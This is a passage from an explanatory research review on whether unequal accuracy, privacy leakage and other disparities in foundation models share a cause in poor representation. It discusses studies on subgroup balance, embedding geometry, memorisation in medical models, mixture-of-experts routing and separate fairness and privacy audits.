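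None of the models was a foundation model either. A language model cannot learn Zulu vocabulary from English text, so removing Zulu text from pretraining would do far more harm than removing women from a census table. The experiments are good evidence against the idea that scarcity alone causes unequal accuracy. Farnadi and colleagues make the more careful claim that disparities stem "not just from limited data points, but from fundamental differences within their distributions".

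Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, tested when such differences matter by fine-tuning models on equal-sized datasets in which a group's share ranged from 0 to 100%. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate for older patients whether or not its fine-tuning data included any. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if its fine-tuning data included none of them. The distance between the groups' embeddings predicted which of these would happen, but a group's rarity in the pretraining data did not.

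Alloula and colleagues measured this distance by total variation, which is 0 if two groups' embeddings have the same distribution and 1 if they do not overlap at all. They compared only cases with the same correct label. If the distance is at most ε for each label, and developers train two classifiers on the same fixed embeddings with different shares of each group, then

change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy.

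With ε = 0.02 and no change in overall accuracy, rebalancing the data cannot change either group's accuracy by more than 4 percentage points.

The researchers also tested two foundation models for radiology. Balancing the fine-tuning data by gender or race, which the embeddings of chest X-rays separated only weakly, had little effect. Balancing by X-ray angle or procedure type, which the embeddings separated more strongly, raised the groups' average accuracy by 2 to 3 points. Scarcity therefore seems to matter mainly where the model represents a group's data differently, which fits Farnadi and colleagues' version of the premise.

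A model can place a group far from everyone else and still fail to capture differences among that group's members, so the separation between two groups doesn't measure how well the model represents either of them.

### From representation to errors

The definition of total variation also gives the cascade some support. If the embeddings of two groups of patients with a disease differ by at most ε in total variation, the miss rates of any classifier that uses only those embeddings also differ by at most ε. A gap in missed diagnoses therefore requires some difference in how the model embeds the groups. But that difference could be a shift in position, like the lower harm scores of requests in low-resource languages, without any loss of detail.

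Speech models offer more direct evidence. In *Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings*, Herron, Rossato and colleagues (2026) studied how six models embed phonemes, the individual sounds of a language. From recordings of 951 English speakers, they measured how far apart each model placed examples of the same phoneme from the same speaker. The examples were more scattered for children than for adults, and for African American speakers than for white speakers. In the final layers, they were also more scattered for speakers with Latino or Asian accents than for native speakers. A simple classifier recognised the more scattered phonemes less accurately in every model and every demographic comparison.

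Herron and colleagues conclude that scatter in how a model represents a group's sounds is probably a larger problem than a consistent shift. If the model placed those sounds in a consistent but different position, a classifier trained mostly on other people would misread them, and training it on that group alone should help the group a lot. Such training usually helped little, and a classifier trained only on children did not work better even for children.

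These results support a link between poor representation and errors, but they don't look like flattening, because these speakers' embeddings vary too much and flattening removes variation. Scarce training data may not be the cause. Herron and colleagues cite their earlier finding that speech models pretrained on other languages favour the same groups of English speakers, which suggests that some voices are harder to model whatever the training data. Some of the scatter could also come from the software that marks where each sound begins and ends, if it is less accurate for the same speakers. Only 98 speakers had a recorded ethnicity, so the racial comparison is the least certain.

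### Demographic encoding and leaks

*Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) tests whether unequal accuracy and privacy leaks have a common source in the embeddings by measuring both in the same chest X-ray models. The researchers took embeddings from three foundation models with fixed weights: BiomedCLIP, trained on scientific images and captions; RAD-DINO, trained on X-rays; and DINOv2, trained on general images. They then trained classifiers, called heads, to detect diseases from these embeddings.

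The main dataset was CheXpert, from which they sampled 15,000 patients. For each configuration, they trained 200 heads, each on a random half of 10,500 patients, so that every patient's records were in the training data of exactly 100 heads. They measured three things:

- Encoding was the probability that a linear probe gave to a patient's true sex, race or age group, corrected for the size of the group.
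- Leakage was the success of membership inference on a patient's records.
- The fairness gap was the difference between groups in underdiagnosis, the rate at which a head called sick patients healthy.

The foundation models encoded demographics strongly. Probes on RAD-DINO's embeddings predicted sex almost perfectly and age group with an AUROC of 0.90. But the patients whose demographics were easiest to predict were not the ones whose data leaked most. A non-significant correlation would be weak evidence that encoding and leakage are unrelated, because a small or noisy study can miss a real effect. Askari and Golnari therefore used equivalence tests, which require the data to rule out any effect above a set size. They counted an association as negligible only if the whole 95% confidence interval of the correlation lay between −0.1 and 0.1 and encoding explained less than 1% of the variation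 in leakage that other factors left unexplained.

All 72 associations on CheXpert passed the test of correlation, and the largest correlation was 0.035. On a second dataset, NIH ChestX-ray14, 22 of 28 passed. The six that failed all involved age, and their correlations were negative, meaning that leakage was slightly lower for patients whose age was easier to read.

The researchers then changed the embeddings with LEACE, a method that removes the information a linear classifier could use to identify a group. The table shows the effects on CheXpert for heads with one hidden layer. Age gaps are relative to patients aged 60 to 80, and all gaps are in percentage points.

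| Measure | BiomedCLIP, before | BiomedCLIP, after | RAD-DINO, before | RAD-DINO, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage (AUROC) | 0.698 | 0.700 | 0.907 | 0.913 |
| Underdiagnosis gap, under 40 | 16.7 | 5.4 | 13.6 | 10.1 |
| Underdiagnosis gap, 40 to 60 | 8.6 | 3.5 | 6.9 | 5.1 |
| Underdiagnosis gap, Black and white patients | 9.5 | 4.4 | 10.6 | 9.6 |

Erasure narrowed the age gaps without reducing leakage. A plausible reason is that heads had learned to treat youth as a sign of health, and that association would not reveal whether a particular patient was in the training data. Erasure did not help every age group, since with BiomedCLIP, patients over 80 went from a 2.7-point advantage to a 3.5-point disadvantage. The change in the racial gap was too uncertain to count as an effect.

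Leakage depended much more on how the researchers trained the heads. With RAD-DINO, the AUROC of the attack was 0.694 both for a linear head and for a larger head trained for 5 passes through the data. Training the larger head for 30 passes raised the attack's AUROC to 0.907 without improving the head's diagnoses.

### The best reply for the cascade

Farnadi and colleagues could accept all of these results, because their argument is about how much of a group's real variation the embeddings capture. This can vary independently of how much demographic information the embeddings encode, so measuring that information does not test the root of the cascade. Erasure does not test it either, because it removes information from the embeddings, while Farnadi and colleagues predict what would happen if developers added information.

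One of the study's results fits the cascade better. More information leaked about patients in sparse regions of the embedding space, where there are few similar patients, and about patients with many findings on their X-rays, as Farnadi and colleagues expect of outliers. But the main analysis adjusted for sparsity and for the size of the patient's group. If more information leaked about a marginalized group because it was small and its members lay in sparse regions, this adjustment would remove much of the effect. The study did not compare leakage between groups or report which groups lay in sparse regions, so it leaves this possibility open.

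But a good embedding can also have sparse regions. It should place a patient with a rare combination of diseases far from other patients, and Feldman's theory explains why a model would memorize that patient's record even then. Flattening would make these heads memorize less. If a foundation model gave all members of a group the same embedding, a head would have to give them all the same output and could not memorize one of them separately. Sparsity also explained little of the differences in leakage, adding at most 6.4 percentage points to the share the researchers could explain. The reply therefore supports the claim that unusual patients are more exposed, but not the claim that flattening exposes them.

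The study has other limits. It covers only small heads trained on fixed embeddings of chest X-rays, and fine-tuning a whole model could give different results. It measured leaks of the records used to train the heads, not of the foundation models' pretraining data. The erasure was also incomplete, since a nonlinear probe could still identify sex from RAD-DINO's embeddings with an AUROC of 0.994. RAD-DINO's pretraining data included CheXpert images. The confidence intervals for the fairness gaps come from only three runs. On NIH ChestX-ray14, the fairness gaps were small and had a different pattern.

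Some of the other gaps also have known causes outside the embeddings. The explanation method appears to cause much of the gap in explanation quality, and pauses in a recording can lead a speech model to invent text. Farnadi and colleagues acknowledge conflicting evidence on whether biases inside a model predict biases in its use, and call for theoretical work on the question.

### Memorized patients and missed diseases

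The claim that gaps worsen one another needs evidence that one kind of failure leads to another. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, found such a link between memorization and wrong diagnoses. In their example, a patient called Alice contributes three normal electrocardiograms to a model's training data and later returns with a heart attack. Her new recording resembles her old ones in ways unrelated to her health, so the model may partly recognize her and assign a lower probability that anything is wrong.

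The researchers used four datasets of electrocardiograms, chest X-rays and emergency records. They split each patient's records into earlier ones, available for training, and later ones, used only for testing. As in the *Nature* audit, they trained 200 models per dataset on random halves of the patients, and compared the models trained on a returning patient's earlier records with those that were not.

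Most changes in prediction were small, but for some records the estimated probability of a condition changed by over 70 percentage points. Some effects lasted more than 25 years. Training on patients' earlier records made models more likely to miss a disease that was absent from those records, but more accurate for patients whose health had not changed. A hospital that tested a model mostly on stable patients could therefore mistake memorization of their records for an ability to predict disease.

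Knolle and colleagues describe the number of extra missed diagnoses as modest. They also raised the share of new diseases in the test data, so the study is better evidence of the effect's direction than of how often it occurs.

The study lists its lack of results by demographic group as a limitation. It shows that memorization can cause errors, but a privacy gap would widen an accuracy gap only if the extra errors were more common in the group that already had lower accuracy. This is plausible because an earlier audit in *Nature*, by several of the same researchers, found unequal exposure. If memorization caused a missed diagnosis for 2% of returning patients in that group and 1% in another, it would add one percentage point to the gap between them.

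There could also be an opposite effect, because this problem affects only people whose records are in the training data. A group with poor access to hospitals contributes fewer records, so fewer of its members are at risk, even if those who do contribute are more exposed.

The emergency records provide evidence about the role of embeddings. Knolle and colleagues trained three types of model on these records and counted the later records whose predictions changed significantly.

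| Model | Later records affected | Largest change in predicted probability (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 2.25% | 16.7 |
| Neural network | 0.12% | 10.2 |
| Logistic regression | 0.04% | 1.2 |

A random forest learns no embeddings, yet it showed the effect most often, so memorization can cause errors without poor embeddings. Poor embeddings could still make the problem worse in foundation models, which the study did not test.

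The remedy that worked best was differential privacy applied to each patient as a unit, which did not involve representation either. At most two later records were affected at any setting. Protecting single records reduced the effect but did not eliminate it, even at the strict setting of ε = 1, because a patient's other records still revealed the same personal patterns. Patient-level protection reduced accuracy, partly because the researchers had kept only one record per patient. As with other uses of differential privacy, the loss could be larger for some groups.

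For memorization and errors to reinforce each other, errors would also have to increase memorization. Models do tend to memorize records that are hard to predict, but none of the studies described here measured both effects in the same groups. There is better evidence for feedback loops involving people and data, in which badly served users leave and new models train on the output of old ones.

### Four proposed repairs

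Farnadi and colleagues propose four technical remedies, all aimed at representation, and want developers to use them together. They also call for involving marginalized communities throughout development.

One proposal is to group training data by source distribution, so that each batch contains similar records and produces fewer conflicting gradients. In *Group then Scale*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2025) tried a version of this with languages. They briefly fine-tuned a model on each of 18 languages and grouped the languages that changed its weights in similar ways. They then gave each group its own batches and its own sub-networks in the layers that had changed most.

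For a model that began with 560 million parameters, ordinary further training on the same amount of text gave an average perplexity of 21.6, where lower is better. Dividing the languages into six groups by similarity lowered it to 19.5, while dividing them into six groups at random lowered it to 20.9. About a third of the gain therefore came from the extra sub-networks and separate batches, and the rest came from grouping similar languages. Across model sizes, perplexity improved by an average of 11.4%.

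German, which the original model had not learned, improved more than Urdu, so the gains were not limited to languages with little data. With a larger model and nine groups, average perplexity fell from 16.1 to 14.5, but Bengali's rose from 16.8 to 17.8. Grouping languages is also easier than grouping people, because software can usually identify a language. Farnadi and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a good understanding of the underlying distributions, and that filters can mistake a marginalized group's data for low-quality data.

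Another remedy is to measure the geometry of embeddings so that developers can detect flattening directly, but later work makes these measurements harder to interpret. *IdEst* (2026) compared two ways of counting dimensions. Intrinsic dimension is the number of directions in which one can move without leaving the surface where the embeddings lie, and effective rank measures how many directions the embeddings occupy overall. A helix is a single curved line, so its intrinsic dimension is one, but it occupies three dimensions. Better foundation models tended to have a lower intrinsic dimension (a correlation of −0.74 with accuracy) and a higher effective rank (0.49). A low count could therefore indicate either flattening or a good, compact representation, depending on the measure.

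Training settings can affect these measures too. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) found that one of them, how evenly a model's output vectors spread in all directions, varied mainly with weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small. Comparing groups within one model avoids this problem because the setting is the same for every group. Noise can still affect the comparison, as in the speech study, where it made the embeddings of badly served groups more varied.

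### Expert sub-networks

Farnadi and colleagues also want developers to reserve part of a model's capacity for groups that need it. They suggest mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many parallel sub-networks, called experts. In principle, some experts could specialise in a small group's data without competition from the majority's.

Routers do not do this reliably on their own. Hwang (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Mixture-of-Experts via Subgroup Reweighting and Gate Regularization*, found that imbalanced data can lead a router to send a subgroup to only a few experts. Hwang corrected this by giving more weight to rare subgroups and penalizing concentrated routing. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) found that experts were used unevenly in Hebrew and Japanese, and that further pretraining in each language reduced the unevenness. Both languages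 belong to wealthy countries, so this is evidence about too little training text, not about marginalization.

*Overcoming Data Imbalances with Expert Selection Biases* (Tarun, Meister and Bosselut, October 2026) tested the proposal more directly. During training, the researchers added a small bonus to the router's scores for certain experts whenever the text was in a certain language, so that a language's share of the experts could exceed its share of the data. Swahili made up 0.85% of the training text, and they reserved about four times that share of the experts for it, though the router could still choose other experts.

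The specialisation worked. Switching off the four Swahili experts raised the model's error in predicting Swahili by 107%, whereas switching off the four experts that an ordinary model used most for Swahili raised its error by only 9.3%. But the benefit was small. The table shows the change in text-prediction error compared with ordinary training.

| Model size (parameters) | English | Korean | Urdu | Swahili |
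|---|---|---|---|---|
| 345 million | +0.05% | −0.01% | −0.23% | −0.55% |
| 3 billion | −0.01% | −0.11% | −0.31% | −0.40% |
| 10.6 billion | +0.02% | 0.00% | −0.10% | −0.30% |

Swahili, the rarest language, gained most at every model size, as the proposal predicts, but its gain shrank as the models grew. Across all types of data tested, the method helped as much as adding 18.5% more training data in the smallest model and 2.7% in the largest. Competition for capacity therefore seems to explain only a small part of Swahili's disadvantage in these models. Farnadi and colleagues allow for this, saying that existing capacity may be enough to learn marginalized groups' data.

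Strict separation worked less well. In a test with eight languages, assigning each language its own fixed experts reduced the error for Khmer by 4.1% but raised it for Swahili by 1.0%, and it did not help the seven smaller languages on average. A language with little text may lose more from being separated from other languages than it gains from having its own experts.

Adding experts for all languages also reduces error by similar amounts in low-resource and high-resource ones. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) increased the number of experts from 1 to 32 in models covering 200 languages, and the error fell by 0.218 in low-resource languages and 0.196 in high-resource ones.

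### Letting the model guide data collection

The remaining proposal is to use the model to find where it has little information about a group, then collect data on those areas. Farnadi and colleagues suggest active learning, in which a model selects the examples it would learn most from. They concede that a model's estimate of its own weak spots may be wrong and could repeat existing biases.

Alloula and colleagues' method partly tests this idea, since it uses embeddings to decide which data to collect. It correctly predicted that radiology developers would gain more from balancing their data by X-ray angle than by race or gender. However, the method predicts when more data from a group would help with one task and does not find missing knowledge. The researchers warn that developers could misuse it to avoid investing in data about marginalized groups.

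Flattening would be especially hard to find this way. If a model treats "he be driving" and "he driving" as the same sentence, nothing inside it indicates that a distinction is missing. Farnadi and colleagues suggest looking for distinct concepts with nearly identical embeddings, but someone who knows the dialect has to say which concepts are distinct. The quality of the new labels also matters. In Ceccon and colleagues' experiments with 20% of labels wrong, the gap for unmarried people was 13 points smaller when the training data excluded them entirely.

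### Better embeddings and smaller gaps

The evidence is mixed on whether repairing representation reduces even the accuracy gap. In simulations, *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) gave each minority subgroup its own direction of variation in the embeddings. Adapting the model along those directions restored accuracy for the subgroups, while a standard method with the same budget selected directions important for the majority. A repair should work this way if the cascade argument is right, but the researchers had built the problem into the simulated data.

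*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) used seven datasets of real images to compare pretrained models with models trained from scratch. Pretraining raised overall accuracy without harming any subgroup and particularly helped the worst-served ones. But it did not consistently narrow the gap between subgroups, because better features can help all subgroups at once.

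*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) had more success by building fairness into pretraining. The model learned to make predictions from embeddings that hid people's sensitive traits. On 120 tasks based on US census data, it treated groups more equally while remaining about as accurate as its competitors. This method reduces demographic encoding and does not add detail about any group, so its success supports intervening early in development but not the cascade's account of the cause.

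The language trials measured how well models predict text or do tasks. They did not test whether Urdu or Swahili speakers also became less exposed to leaks or received more stable answers and better explanations. The claim that improving representation reduces all the gaps is therefore largely untested.

### Separate causes and separate audits

The rival view is that the gaps have different causes and that developers should measure and repair each gap separately. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) supports this view with a proof that disparities can come from three sources. The task may be harder for one group, for instance if a disease is less visible in that group's X-rays. The learning procedure may favour some groups over others. Or the model may be unable to represent accurate decisions for a group, even with plentiful, balanced and correctly labelled data. This third source resembles the poor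 representation at the root of the cascade, so under this theory poor representation is one cause of disparity but not the only one.

Askari and Golnari conclude that hospitals should audit fairness and privacy separately. With RAD-DINO on CheXpert, replacing a linear head with the larger head trained for 30 passes raised the share of highly exposed patients (an AUROC of at least 0.9) from 1.4% to 59.6%. Diagnostic performance hardly changed, so an audit of accuracy alone would have missed the increase in exposure.

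Separate audits make sense even if the gaps share a cause, because the same weakness in the embeddings could lead to a large privacy gap in one product and almost none in another, depending on how each company trains its classifier. If the gaps have separate causes, they would also need separate repairs. Researchers could test for a shared cause by improving a model's embeddings for one group, for example with further pretraining on that group's text, while keeping the later training data and method the same. They would measure errors, privacy leaks, stability and the quality of explanations for every group before and after the change. If all the gaps narrowed together, and a similar amount of unrelated text had no such effect, the results would directly support the cascade.
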